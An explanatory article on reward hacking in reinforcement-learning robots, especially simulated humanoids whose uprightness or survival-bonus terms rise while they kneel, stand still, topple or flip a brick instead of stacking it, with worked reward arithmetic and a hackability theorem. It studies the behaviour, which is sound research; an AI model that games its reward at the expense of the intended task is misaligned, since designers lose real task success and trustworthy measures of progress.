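# Reward hacking in robot learning: when one reward term rises and the robot still fails, as in humanoid balancing

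## Reward terms and the task behind them

Reward hacking in robot learning occurs when a robot trained to collect a numerical reward does so through behaviour that misses the reward's purpose. Designers usually add up several reward terms, such as those for an upright torso, time without a fall and forward movement, and one term can rise throughout training while the robot kneels, freezes or topples. Humanoid balancing is a good example because the angle of the torso is easy to measure and looks much like balance.

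### How a simulated robot learns

The robot is trained by reinforcement learning. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour, describes this as a method in which an agent learns by repeated trial and error to maximise a numerical signal. Training produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, for choosing the robot's next action from its sensor readings. At each short time step in the simulator, the policy outputs an action, the simulator calculates how the body moves, and a few lines of code compute a reward from the result.

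Gymnasium is an open library of training environments, and its *Humanoid* is a widely used simulated body. According to the documentation, the policy receives 348 numbers describing the body's positions, speeds and forces, and outputs 17 torques, one for each controlled joint axis. Each step lasts 0.015 seconds, and an episode runs for up to 1,000 steps, or about 15 seconds, before the simulator puts the body back on its feet and starts again. The episode ends early, which is called termination, if the centre of the torso drops below 1.0 metre or rises above 2.0 metres. A robot that falls therefore loses whatever reward the remaining steps would have brought.

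The goal of training is to raise the return, the reward added up over an episode. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight by using a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so the return is r(0) + γ r(1) + γ² r(2) + …, where r(t) is the reward at step t. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, trained a simulated humanoid with γ = 0.99 and 50 actions a second, so a reward two seconds away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

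In each round of training, the simulator runs the current policy many times (each run is a rollout). The algorithm then compares the results and adjusts the network so that actions with better-than-expected returns become more likely. Bora ran 2,048 copies of the robot in parallel for 24 steps a round, for about 13,500 rounds. That comes to some 660 million steps, or five months of robot time, on one laptop's graphics processor. The designers' purpose affects training only through the reward and the rules of the simulation. If two behaviours earn the same return, training does not favour the one the designers intended.

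### What goes into a humanoid's reward

The single number that the robot receives at each step is normally a composite reward, a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each rᵢ is a reward term, which measures one thing, and each wᵢ is a weight that the designer sets. A negative weight turns the term into a penalty. The reward for Gymnasium's humanoid has four terms. At each step, the robot earns 5 points if it has not fallen and 1.25 points for each metre per second of forward speed, with small penalties for large torques and hard contacts. At a walking speed of 1 metre per second, it earns 6.25 points a step before penalties, 5 of them for not having fallen.

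Humanoid rewards differ from one project to the next, but five kinds of term turn up again and again.

| Term | What it measures | What designers want from it |
|---|---|---|
| Uprightness | Tilt of the torso's long axis away from vertical | A posture from which the robot can stand and walk |
| Height | Height of the torso, pelvis or head above the ground | Extended legs, with no crouching or kneeling |
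| Survival bonus | A constant for each step without a fall | Long episodes |
| Speed | Forward velocity, or its match to a commanded velocity | Movement towards somewhere |
| Effort | Size of the torques, or of sudden changes in them | Smooth motion that spares the motors |

Gymnasium's reward has no term for keeping the torso upright and relies on the height limits to rule out a fall. Research projects often add many terms for posture. The reward in *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026) penalises a tilted base. It also penalises feet that come too close together, because a narrow stance shrinks the support area, the patch of ground that the feet enclose. Further terms reward the robot for keeping its knees about 0.27 metres apart and its centre of gravity over the midpoint between its ankles. Termination brings a large penalty. Three weights penalise different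 groups of joints for straying from their default angles, ranging from −0.5 for certain hip joints to −0.02 for most of the leg. Each of these terms measures something that tends to accompany good balance rather than good balance itself.

### Why designers use so many terms

A simpler reward would score only the task itself, giving one point if the robot is still standing ten seconds after a push and nothing otherwise. But at the start of training, the untrained network sends more or less random commands to the motors, and the robot falls every time. Every rollout scores zero, so the algorithm has no better rollout to learn from. More generally, *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2025) explains that when the task reward is sparse, or arrives many steps after the actions that produced it, estimates of it become noisy and leave little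 signal for training. Designers respond by adding terms that give feedback at every step, which is called shaping.

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, tested how much the extra terms matter. A simulated arm with six joints and three fingers had to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The team trained ten agents on each version of the reward. When the only reward was 1 for a finished stack, no agent learned the task. With an added 0.25 for lifting the brick, agents slowly learned to grasp it. With a further 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick, they learned to grasp much sooner but got no further. Agents learned to stack only when the team also added terms that grew smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and as the brick neared its destination.

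In the same experiments, Popov and colleagues also started episodes at points along the path of an already successful controller, and the stacking reward alone was then enough. This complicates the case for shaping, because the intermediate terms helped get the arm close to success but were not needed to define it.

Designers reward a proxy, a computable quantity that stands in for the real goal, when success is rare or the goal is hard to write as code. Dharna and colleagues give politeness in conversation as an example of a goal that is hard to code; for a robot, a natural gait or a gentle touch would also qualify. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods that use language models to write and revise reward code. It explains that easily optimised rewards may encourage the wrong behaviour, while rewards that match the goal, such as a bare completion signal, may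 be too sparse to learn from.

Even a sensible proxy can limit how well a robot does its task. Lee and colleagues imagine a humanoid that should walk fast and is also rewarded for walking like a person. The second term may help it to walk at all, but then keep it from finding a faster gait that looks nothing like a person's. They therefore track the return for the task separately from the return for the helper terms. They note that the usual practice is to add the two and search for a workable weight by hand, which is tedious and takes a lot of computing.

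### Reward hacking, and a narrower problem inside it

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is the standard reference for the term "reward hacking", which it lists as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning. It presents reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading, an older name for an agent's tampering with its own reward signal. In the paper's account, the objective a designer writes down has some easy solution that formally maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". In the paper's running example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may shut its eyes. If it is instead rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses, because cleaning normally requires bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain.

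*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from DeepMind, uses its title phrase for much the same thing as reward hacking. One of its examples is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners that circled for points instead of finishing the course. The article attributes such failures to the specification, not the learning algorithm. A stronger algorithm may even produce worse results for the designer, since it can find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

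For robots, reward hacking can be defined as obtaining high reward through behaviour that does not achieve what the designers intended the reward to produce. A balancing policy has no intent, although the word "hacking" suggests it. Training has shifted the network towards whatever earned more reward.

A narrower problem with a composite reward is that a single term can improve while the task measure stays flat or falls. The task measure tracks what the designers want, such as how many seconds the robot stays on its feet after a push, and they keep it out of the reward so that training cannot act on it directly. Bora tried to train a simulated humanoid to lift one leg and stand on the other, making seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration. Each change moved the term it targeted, but none got the robot onto one leg. Because this is one researcher's robot in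 one simulator, it shows that the problem occurs but gives little indication of how often.

### The arm that flipped the brick

The stacking arm of Popov and colleagues also produced what is probably the best-known robot example of reward hacking. The arm was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, it earned reward for the height of the red brick's bottom face, measured while the arm was not touching the brick. This is a reasonable proxy, because the bottom face of a stacked red brick is a full brick's height above the table, and a simulator can read that height at every step. The no-contact condition was presumably meant to stop the arm from earning reward by holding the brick in the air.

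The arm could raise the bottom face of the brick in two ways. It could grip the brick, carry it across, line it up with the other one and let go, but an error at any stage would mean no stack. Or it could turn the brick over where it lay, so that the bottom face was on top. The second way was far easier, and the reward as written did not distinguish between them, so the arm turned the brick over.

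In the original paper, Popov and colleagues mention the flip in only one clause, in a list of unexpected failures from when they were designing the reward. They attribute it to a *grasping* reward that used the wrong reference point on the brick. Their final version rewarded grasping when the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, reasoning that only a brick in the gripper could be that high. Whether that reasoning holds depends on which point of the brick one measures. The two accounts differ on whether the faulty term was meant to reward the grasp or the finished stack, but in both, the reward used the height of one part of the brick as a proxy for the position of the whole brick.

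According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller specification would also have required the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to be aligned with the top of the blue brick. These conditions are easy to write down once somebody has seen the flip, but hard to think of beforehand. Popov and colleagues eventually trained policies that stacked the brick in 95.5% of 1,000 trials from random starting positions, so the arm and the algorithm were capable of the task.

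### Three patterns in the numbers

A report that the uprightness term rose and the robot still failed can describe three different situations, depending on how the rest of the reward changed.

The definition of reward hacking applies in full when the total reward is high but the robot fails the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports on 67 learned policies for HumanoidBench, a suite of simulated humanoid tasks that includes walking and crawling. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters, two of the paper's authors, judged all nine unnatural. An unnatural gait is less serious than a failed task, though. Stronger evidence comes from two controllers that the team scripted by hand to test which behaviors the benchmark would reward. Both earned comparable rewards, one by hopping along while facing backward and the other by rocking in place,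 which is not walking by any definition. In a simulated care task from the same study, a policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain.

A robot may give up reward on one term to gain or keep it on another. *RDA* (2026), which describes a system that uses a model to judge rollouts and revise the reward, gives the example of a humanoid that sinks from a walk into a crouched crawl on its way to a package. Its forward-speed term holds at 0.78 while its posture term drops to 0.38. These figures come from a sample answer in a prompt, so they illustrate the pattern but are not measurements. Popov and colleagues observed a real case in which some agents held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Such a trade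 counts as reward hacking if the total reward ends up high and the task is not done.

One reward term can rise while the total reward stays low. Suppose a humanoid learns to hold its torso vertical for the half second before its knees give way. Its average uprightness per step climbs, but its episodes remain short, so it collects little survival bonus and its total stays low. This is closer to an ordinary failure to learn. It doesn't meet the definition of reward hacking, because the robot is not obtaining high reward. *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026) reports an ordinary failure in a humanoid learning to get up from the ground. The robot trained without the balance-related reward terms, the extra balance information or the gradual increase in difficulty that the full version had. Every episode ended under a rule that stops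 a robot whose centre of mass has not risen for two seconds, and the mean reward was −115.3, compared with +379.2 for the full version. The paper reports no single term rising during that run, but if the uprightness term had risen, an engineer who watched only that curve could have mistaken the run for progress.

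## Why an upright torso is not balance

An uprightness term measures only the tilt of the robot's torso. Whether the robot stays on its feet depends on where its center of mass is relative to its feet and how fast that center is moving. Both can be badly wrong for balance even when the torso is perfectly vertical.

### The cosine of the tilt

An imaginary arrow, one unit long, runs up the torso from the hips to the neck. If the torso leans at an angle θ from the vertical, the tip of the arrow is cos θ higher than its base. The cosine is 1 for a vertical torso, 0 for a horizontal one and −1 for an upside-down one.

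A physical robot can get the same cosine from its inertial sensor, which gives the direction of gravity relative to the torso. The component of that direction along the torso's long axis, called projected gravity, equals the cosine apart from its sign. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) reward a simulated Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid, for increasing this component as it gets up from the floor.

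The cosine of the tilt angle hardly changes near the vertical. It is still 0.985 at 10 degrees and 0.94 at 20 degrees. Some designers turn it into a score with a threshold. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, train the same robot and give the full score for any cosine of at least 0.99, which allows a tilt of up to about 8 degrees. The score falls smoothly beyond that.

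Isaac Gym, a simulator from NVIDIA that runs thousands of robots in parallel on a graphics processor, has a more lenient threshold. Lee and colleagues print the reward code for its humanoid in their appendix. The uprightness part amounts to this:

r_up = w_up if cos θ > 0.93, and 0 otherwise

A cosine of 0.93 corresponds to a tilt of about 21.6 degrees, so a robot that leans 21 degrees gets the whole bonus and one that leans 22 degrees gets none of it. Straightening up from 21 degrees to vertical brings no further reward.

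The same code sets the survival bonus at 2.0 per step but leaves the uprightness weight, w_up, as a parameter, so the code alone does not determine how much uprightness counts relative to survival. When the torso drops below a set height, also a parameter, the code replaces the reward for that step with a fixed "death cost" and ends the episode. The reward also includes terms for facing the target and moving towards it, and penalties for effort and for bending joints to their limits. In their experiments, Lee and colleagues count only movement towards the target as the task reward, and treat uprightness and survival as helper terms.

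The uprightness term does not include the legs, so it has the same value whether they are straight, folded under the body or off the ground.

### What balance requires

A robot at rest stays up if its centre of mass, the average position of all its mass, is above the support area. If the centre of mass is outside that area, gravity tips the robot over the nearest edge, whatever the angle of its torso. A robot can therefore balance with its torso almost horizontal if it bends at the waist and pushes its hips back, and it can fall with its torso vertical if its legs slant backward from the hips.

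For a moving robot, position is not enough. A robot whose centre of mass is over its feet but moving quickly forward may already be certain to fall, unless it takes a step. Engineers usually analyse this with the linear inverted pendulum, a model that treats the whole robot as a single mass at a constant height h on a weightless leg. If the foot presses on the ground at point p, the mass at horizontal position x accelerates away from that point:

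ẍ = (g/h)(x − p)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The farther the mass is from the pressure point, the harder gravity pulls it away. The capture point ξ combines the position of the mass with its velocity ẋ:

ξ = x + ẋ / √(g/h)

Differentiating this and substituting the first equation gives a simple rule for how the capture point moves:

ξ̇ = √(g/h) (ξ − p)

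If the foot can press on the ground exactly at the capture point, the right-hand side is zero, so the capture point stays put and the mass coasts to a stop above it. If the capture point is beyond the edge of the foot, ξ − p can't reach zero and grows exponentially. *Emergence of Human-comparable Balancing Behaviors by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Komura and Li, 2018) describes the capture point as the place where a robot can step to come to a complete stop. For a robot that does not step, the paper puts the capture point's limit at the edge of the foot.

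*Humanoid Whole-Body Locomotion on Narrow Terrain via Dynamic Balance and Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure, the zero moment point. This is the point on the ground where gravity and the body's inertia together have no tipping effect. If it lies inside the support area, the robot is in dynamic balance, meaning its feet do not roll over an edge.

### A vertical torso on its way down

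In a hypothetical example, a robot's torso is vertical and its centre of mass is 0.9 metres high, directly above its ankles, and moving forward at 0.5 metres per second. The square root of g/h is about 3.3 per second, so the capture point lies 0.5 / 3.3, or about 0.15 metres, ahead of the ankles. The feet extend only 0.10 metres in front of the ankles, so within the model the robot must step or fall.

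The uprightness term takes no account of any of this. The cosine is 1, so the robot earns the full bonus.

The formula also gives the fastest speed from which this robot could stop without taking a step, which is 0.10 metres times 3.3 per second, or 0.33 metres per second. Its torso would look the same at 0.3 metres per second as at 0.5, although at 0.5 the robot would fall unless it took a step.

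Even if the robot presses on the ground right at its toes, which is the most its ankles can do, its centre of mass passes the toes after about 0.24 seconds, by the pendulum equation. If the robot topples stiffly about its ankles, like a plank, it takes roughly 0.68 seconds to reach a tilt of 21.6 degrees, Isaac Gym's threshold for the full uprightness bonus. It would therefore keep earning the bonus for more than 0.4 seconds after its centre of mass had left the support area. If it bends at the hips to keep its torso vertical, it can earn the bonus until the height rule ends the episode.

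The model leaves out the body's rotation. By swinging its arms or bending sharply at the hips, a real robot can recover from a slightly larger push than the formula allows. But bending at the hips tilts the torso, so the uprightness term may penalize a movement that keeps the robot from falling. In simulations for *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery*, the trained robot absorbed pushes of 50 to 100 newtons at the ankles, used its hips for pushes of 100 to 200 newtons, and stepped when pushed harder. One of the study's tests judged recovery mainly by height. The centre of mass had to stay above 0.85 metres for at least a second with little vertical movement, while the torso could tilt up to 72 degrees from vertical, which is a very loose limit.

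Getting up from the floor creates a similar conflict. He et al. point out that the torso has to tilt down for some seconds before it can tilt up, so a robot on its way to standing temporarily loses uprightness reward.

### Postures that earn the full bonus

A robot can keep its torso vertical in several ways without standing. Other reward terms and termination rules exclude some of them.

| Behaviour with a vertical torso | What commonly excludes it | What does not |
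|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | A height term; a height limit above kneeling height; a reward for vertical shins or for standing on the feet | A survival bonus, if the height limit is too low |
| Sitting on the ground | A height term or limit; a reward for standing on the feet | A term for low speed |
| Squatting deeply | A height term or limit | A reward for feet on the ground |
| Sinking straight down as the knees give way | A penalty on downward speed; a height limit, once the robot is low enough | A term for keeping the mass over the feet |
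| Toppling while the hips bend to keep the torso vertical | Terms for the horizontal position and speed of the centre of mass | A height limit, until the fall is nearly over |

A robot that is kneeling, sitting or squatting is statically balanced, because its center of mass is above the area enclosed by its knees and toes, its seat and heels, or its feet. A reward for static balance that counts every contact point as support would therefore not penalize these postures. Even the capture point doesn't distinguish a robot that squats or sinks straight down from one that stands, since its mass never moves sideways. To describe standing, designers also have to specify how high the body should be and which parts of it should support the robot.

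Yang and colleagues do roughly this for a simulated two-dimensional humanoid. They divide balancing into six objectives, and only two, the torso and pelvis angles, concern uprightness. The others are the horizontal position, height, horizontal speed and vertical speed of the centre of mass. They give height a weight of 5 and the other objectives a weight of 1 because, they explain, the robot has to counteract gravity. He and colleagues add terms for standing on both feet and for steadily increasing the force on them. Huang and colleagues reward vertical shins, which a kneeling robot does not have, but only once the robot's base is above 0.45 metres.

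A height term can still give a high score to a robot that is nowhere near standing. Huang and colleagues give equal weight to head height and base orientation in the group of rewards that defines the task. The head-height score is 1 from a height of 1 metre upward and falls along a bell curve to 0.1 at ground level. By that formula, a robot sitting upright with its head at 0.6 metres would score about 0.69 for height and 1 for orientation, or 85% of the maximum for the pair. The full reward has many more terms, and several of them start only when the base is high enough, so sitting is less rewarding overall than these two scores suggest. Still, an engineer who looked at those two scores alone could easily mistake a seated robot for one that had nearly learned to stand. *PhoneBot* (2026), which describes a small humanoid built around a smartphone, has one uprightness term that depends on height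 and another that rewards a vertical torso at any height.

Ending the episode when the robot drops below a height limit is stricter. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues, 2022) notes that designers widely use early termination to handle failures such as a humanoid's fall. If the robot starts on its feet, a limit above kneeling height ends the episode before it can kneel, sit or finish collapsing.

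The same rule does not work for a robot that has to learn to get up, because the robot starts below the limit. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) trains a humanoid to imitate athletic movements from video and to recover from falls. When the robot started from random fallen positions under the usual rule, every episode ended after one step. The team then tried a tolerance of three seconds (150 steps) before termination. The policy learned to last about that long, but it neither stood up nor followed the full movement.

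### Does a vertical torso ever mean standing?

*TDMPBC* (2025), which trains a humanoid partly by having it imitate its own most successful runs, treats only standing (an uprightness score of 1) and lying fallen (a score of 0) as stable. If that is right, then contrary to the argument so far, a torso that stays vertical for a long time is good evidence that the robot is standing.

Average torso uprightness is a reasonable approximation of balance in some set-ups. If episodes run to their full length even after a fall, a robot that topples early spends most of the episode on the floor, so its average uprightness is low. Early termination weakens this connection because it removes the time on the floor from the average. A robot can also keep its torso upright indefinitely while kneeling or sitting.

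Two groups working on the G1 at about the same time interpreted torso uprightness differently. To indicate whether the robot has reached a stable standing posture, He and colleagues plot uprightness during training, alongside a separate curve for torso height. Huang and colleagues take a nearly vertical trunk as a sign that the robot has managed to sit up on the ground. At that point in training, the simulator starts to pull the robot upward with up to 200 newtons to help it discover the rest of the movement. Huang and colleagues' reading seems safer because it doesn't assume that the legs have lifted the body.

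### Training runs that stopped short of standing

A clear case would be a documented run in which the uprightness score rose while the robot failed to stand, with figures for both. The 2025 and 2026 studies of robots getting up come close but do not report those figures.

He et al. count a trial as a success if the robot's head is at least 1.1 metres high at the end. One reduced version of their method succeeded from a face-up start in only 24.8% of trials, yet its mean head height was 0.83 metres. If head height averaged 1.24 metres in its successful trials, as it did with the full method, it averaged about 0.7 metres in the failed ones. This suggests that many of the robots got partway up, but the average doesn't show how many sat, crouched or stayed down. The result also isn't clear evidence of a problem with the reward, because the reduced version had trained from a single lying position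 with a simplified body shape, while the test used many positions and the full shape.

The same comparison includes a policy trained with rewards from earlier work on animated characters. It had the highest mean head height from a face-up start, 1.27 metres, and passed the success test in 92.6% of trials. But He and colleagues report that it kept jumping after it got up, so it achieved good head height without standing steadily. They also name reward hacking as a possible weakness of their own method, giving the milder example of a robot that sometimes raises its hands unnaturally for balance.

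Huang and colleagues report more complete failures. When they replaced their separate value estimates for each group of rewards with a single estimate, the robot never stood up on any of four terrains. Without the upward pull, it failed everywhere except on a platform that supported its trunk from the start. They attribute this to the difficulty of getting from a fall to a stable kneel. They report success rates, foot movement, smoothness and energy, but no uprightness scores for the failed runs.

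*Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles* gives separate figures for some reward terms in its failed run, in which the robot never left the ground. The score for maintaining the height of the centre of mass was 0.17, compared with 13.23 for the full version, and the score for having the feet under the centre of mass was 0.00, compared with 1.58. The reward also included a term for torso posture, but the comparison omits it, so we can't tell from these figures what angle the torso ended at.

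The closest match comes from *KungfuAthleteBot*, which removed the height reward and kept the reward for the orientation of the robot's base. The robot followed the movement for 300 to 400 of 500 steps but did not recover from falls. This fits the idea that orientation alone can't teach a robot to stand, though the study tested only one movement and gives no orientation scores. None of these studies reports an uprightness value for a robot that failed to stand, so the toppling robot with the vertical torso remains a hypothetical example. When *KungfuAthleteBot* removed the orientation reward instead, training became unstable and collapsed after about 5,000 rounds, so the robot needed that reward even though it was not enough on its own.

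## How a weighted sum lets an easy term replace a hard one

In a weighted sum, a point from one reward term counts as much as a point from any other, so a high score on one term can compensate for a low score on another. A humanoid that stays on its feet with its torso vertical earns the full survival and uprightness rewards, whether or not it walks. If walking is difficult and often ends in a fall, the robot may collect more reward by giving up on speed and maximizing the other two terms. The uprightness term and the total reward then both rise while the robot stands still.

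The weights set the exchange rate. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, print a humanoid reward that they use as a baseline for their own method, in which a language model writes reward code and people judge videos of the resulting behaviour. It closely resembles Gymnasium's reward but has different constants:

r = 15 + 3.125 v − 0.05 ‖a‖²

Here v is the forward speed in metres per second, and ‖a‖² is the sum of the squares of the 17 motor commands. Episodes end under the same rules as in Gymnasium. The 15 points are the survival bonus, so one step without a fall earns as much as the speed term would at 4.8 metres per second, a fast run.

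### When standing still earns more than walking

Suppose a robot can either stand for a whole episode of N steps, or walk at speed v and fall after T steps. Let b be the survival bonus per step and c the reward for each metre per second. Ignoring effort costs, standing earns bN and walking earns (b + cv)T, so standing earns more when

T/N < b / (b + cv)

With the constants from *REvolve*, standing for 1,000 steps earns 15,000 points. Walking at 1 metre per second earns 18.125 points a step, so a robot must walk for 828 steps to earn as much. A robot that walks at that speed for 800 steps (12 seconds at Gymnasium's step length) and then falls earns 14,500 points, less than if it had stood still for all 1,000 steps.

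Discounting shortens the walk that is needed. With a discount factor γ, the condition becomes

(1 − γᵀ) / (1 − γᴺ) < b / (b + cv)

Hazra and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99, which lowers the break-even point to about 175 steps, or 2.6 seconds. A reward 175 steps away counts only 17% as much as an immediate one, so the standing robot gains little from the rest of its long episode.

The break-even point also depends on how fast the robot walks:

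| Forward speed (m/s) | Steps needed to match standing, no discounting | Steps needed with γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 960 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 906 | 235 |
| 1 | 828 | 175 |
| 2 | 706 | 122 |
| 5 | 490 | 67 |

The top row matters most early in training, because a robot's first attempts at walking are slow and soon end in a fall. Leaving out effort changes these figures only slightly. If the motor commands lie between −1 and 1, the range given in *REvolve*, the effort term can subtract at most 0.85 points a step. Even if the walking robot lost that much every step and the standing robot lost nothing, the figures for 1 metre per second would rise only to about 870 and 200 steps.

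A learning robot falls at unpredictable times, so suppose instead that walking at 1 metre per second carries the same chance p of a fall at every step. The discounted return is then (b + cv) / (1 − γ(1 − p)) for walking and b / (1 − γ) for standing. Standing has the higher return once p exceeds about 0.2%, or an average of one fall every 475 steps (7 seconds). This average is longer than the 175 steps in the table because, with discounting, an unusually early fall lowers the return more than an unusually late one raises it.

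A robot that walked for the whole episode would earn 18,125 points, so walking is still the best behaviour under this reward. But training changes the policy a little at a time, and a robot that stands securely gains only a fraction of a point per step by starting to shuffle, while risking the rest of its survival bonus. Standing can therefore be a local optimum, meaning that no small change to it earns more, even though walking would.

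The standing robot collects 83% of a perfect walker's return without moving forward. Hazra and colleagues also score the task separately, using the robot's average forward speed if it lasts all 1,000 steps and zero if it falls sooner. The standing robot would score zero on this measure, so its behaviour fits the definition of reward hacking. The break-even figures are calculated from the published constants and are not experimental results.

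### Experiments with the survival bonus

The size of the survival bonus affects which of two policies earns more only if at least one of them falls early. If both last the full episode, the bonus adds the same amount to each. A larger bonus increases the reward a robot loses by falling early. Suppose the speed term is worth 1 point for each metre per second and the robot walks at 1 metre per second. Without a bonus, walking any distance before falling earns more than standing still for the whole episode. With a bonus of 1, the robot has to walk for more than half the episode to earn more than it would by standing, and with a bonus of 5, for more than five sixths of it.

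In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) tested bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on Walker2D, a simulated two-legged figure that moves only in a vertical plane. They trained it with TD3, an algorithm that learns to estimate the return while it learns the policy, and averaged ten runs for each bonus value. They left the bonus out of the test scores to make the comparison fair.

A bonus of 1, the simulator's default, gave by far the best results. Without a bonus, the walker struggled to find a basic gait and fell forward, presumably because a dive earns some speed reward on the way down. With a bonus of 5, it balanced but never took a step. Reda and colleagues describe both outcomes as local optima. They caution that they used one algorithm and fairly simple bodies, so a bonus of 1 may not be best for other robots.

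How likely a policy is to get stuck standing still also depends on what it controls. In the experiments above, the policy set the torque at each joint. Reda and colleagues also trained policies that chose target angles, which a low-level controller then held much as a damped spring would. These policies can keep the robot standing by outputting the same angles at every step, which is easy to learn and earns the survival bonus. Walker2D got stuck this way more often than the other bodies. The team avoided the problem by first training it from a wider range of starting poses, then returning to the normal start once it had a basic gait.

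Survival bonuses can trap certain kinds of algorithm at a local optimum, an observation Reda and colleagues attribute to two 2018 papers, one by Henderson and colleagues and the other by Mania, Guy and Recht. This suggests that a bonus that works with one algorithm may not work with another.

A humanoid can learn to run without a survival bonus. The best humanoid reward found by the search in *REvolve* has none. It consists of a speed term that grows exponentially, a small penalty for variation in the numbers that describe the torso's orientation, and a penalty for leaving the permitted range of heights. A robot that stood still would earn almost nothing, and the policy trained on this reward averaged 5.67 metres per second. This does not contradict the Walker2D result, because the body, the algorithm and the speed term were all different, and the reward was the best of roughly a hundred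 candidates.

A large penalty for falling has much the same effect as a large bonus for surviving. A two-legged walker described later stood still because of such a penalty. The effect can also be milder. Kyle Morgenstein, of the University of Texas at Austin, gave an example in a webinar for the robotics company Humanoid, which notes that the views are his own. He showed another group's video of a humanoid robot that used its cameras to cross obstacles and jump over gaps. He called the policy very good but pointed out that the robot kept taking small stutter steps to reorient itself, a fault he calls "Drunken Robot Syndrome".

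Morgenstein suggests that frequent short steps may make sense in simulation, where the largest penalty is usually for falling over, so the robot learns to stay upright above all else. Each step would give it a new chance to put a foot near the capture point. The robot gives up smooth, confident movement, which adds little to its reward, for a lower risk of falling. Morgenstein gives no measurements to support this possible explanation. Retraining the same robot with a smaller falling penalty and counting its steps would test it.

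### When an early fall earns more

A weighted sum can also encourage a robot to end the episode early. If the penalties for effort, jerky motion and bad posture outweigh the positive terms, every additional step lowers the return. Suppose a robot loses a net 0.5 points per step. Over 1,000 steps it loses 500 points, but if a fall ends the episode after 50 steps, it loses only 25. Staying up gives the higher return only if the penalty for a fall is more than 475 points, or about 50 points with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

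A survival bonus larger than the usual penalties solves this problem, but one that is too large again rewards the robot for standing still. The designer has to find a value between these extremes, and the right value shifts during training as the robot moves more smoothly and falls less often.

The robot may also accept a fall to gain reward on another term. Morgenstein mentions that legged robots learning to travel to a goal may throw their bodies into the goal area. He says that in several successful projects, the policy could observe the time left in the episode, which helped it learn that it had time to walk there steadily. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023) warns that an agent may keep "farming" small intermediate rewards or force the episode to end early.

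### Why roughly right weights are not enough

An obvious response is to search for better weights. Hazra and colleagues tried 17 combinations for a simulated car whose reward had separate terms for staying close to the planned path, steering smoothly, keeping to a target speed and keeping clear of obstacles. They scored the resulting driving with a separate measure. The scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.65, and equal weights gave 0.60. Changing the weights can therefore produce very different driving, but the best combination here scored only slightly higher than equal weights.

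In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask more generally when a designer can be sure that improving the proxy will never make the true outcome worse. They begin with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the owner values these at 1, 1.5 and 3 points, but the robot's reward is 1 point for each room. The weights look roughly right, because the owner values all three rooms and the reward includes them all.

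The robot earns 2 points for cleaning the attic and bedroom together and only 1 for cleaning the kitchen, but the owner values the attic and bedroom at 2.5 points together and the kitchen at 3. The robot therefore earns more by cleaning the two easy rooms instead of the important one. If the owner had valued the kitchen at 2 points, the same reward would have been safe, because no choice of rooms would have earned the robot more than another while being worth less to the owner.

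The error does no harm if the robot can clean the whole house, since that is the best outcome by either measure. It matters when the robot has to choose, for instance because the kitchen takes as long as the other two rooms together. Similarly, a skilled humanoid can stay upright and walk forward at the same time, but a humanoid still learning to walk gives up some of one to get the other.

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that they put in opposite order:

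J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁ and J₂ are the average returns under the two rewards. The main theorem covers all policies, including those that choose actions partly at random. Over this set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if it gives every policy the same return, which makes it useless for training.

The proof relies on the return being a sum. Each policy has a set of counts for how often the robot takes each action in each situation, with later occasions given less weight. The return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by its corresponding reward. Each policy is a point in the space of counts, and each reward function defines a direction in which the return rises. If two reward functions have different directions, some small move raises one return and lowers the other. Such a move is always available from a policy that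 acts partly at random, because its probabilities can be changed slightly in any way.

For example, the humanoid reward from *REvolve* gives 15 points for each step without a fall. At 0.015 seconds a step, its speed term gives about 208 points for each metre of progress. Suppose the speed term matches the designers' values, but they value a step without a fall at only 12 points. If a change to the policy adds 10 steps of survival and loses 65 centimetres of progress, the robot gains 150 points and loses about 135, so training favours the change. By the designers' values, it gains 120 and loses about 135, so the change is harmful. Lowering the weight from 15 to 13 would prevent some of these trades, but not all.

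Skalse and colleagues show that this result still holds if one considers only policies that score close to the best possible on the proxy, or only those that choose their actions almost without randomness, so it is not limited to strange policies that no good algorithm would produce. The result changes for a finite list of policies. If at least two policies on the list behave differently, some useful proxy is always unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. This is of limited help to a designer, who would need to know the list in advance.

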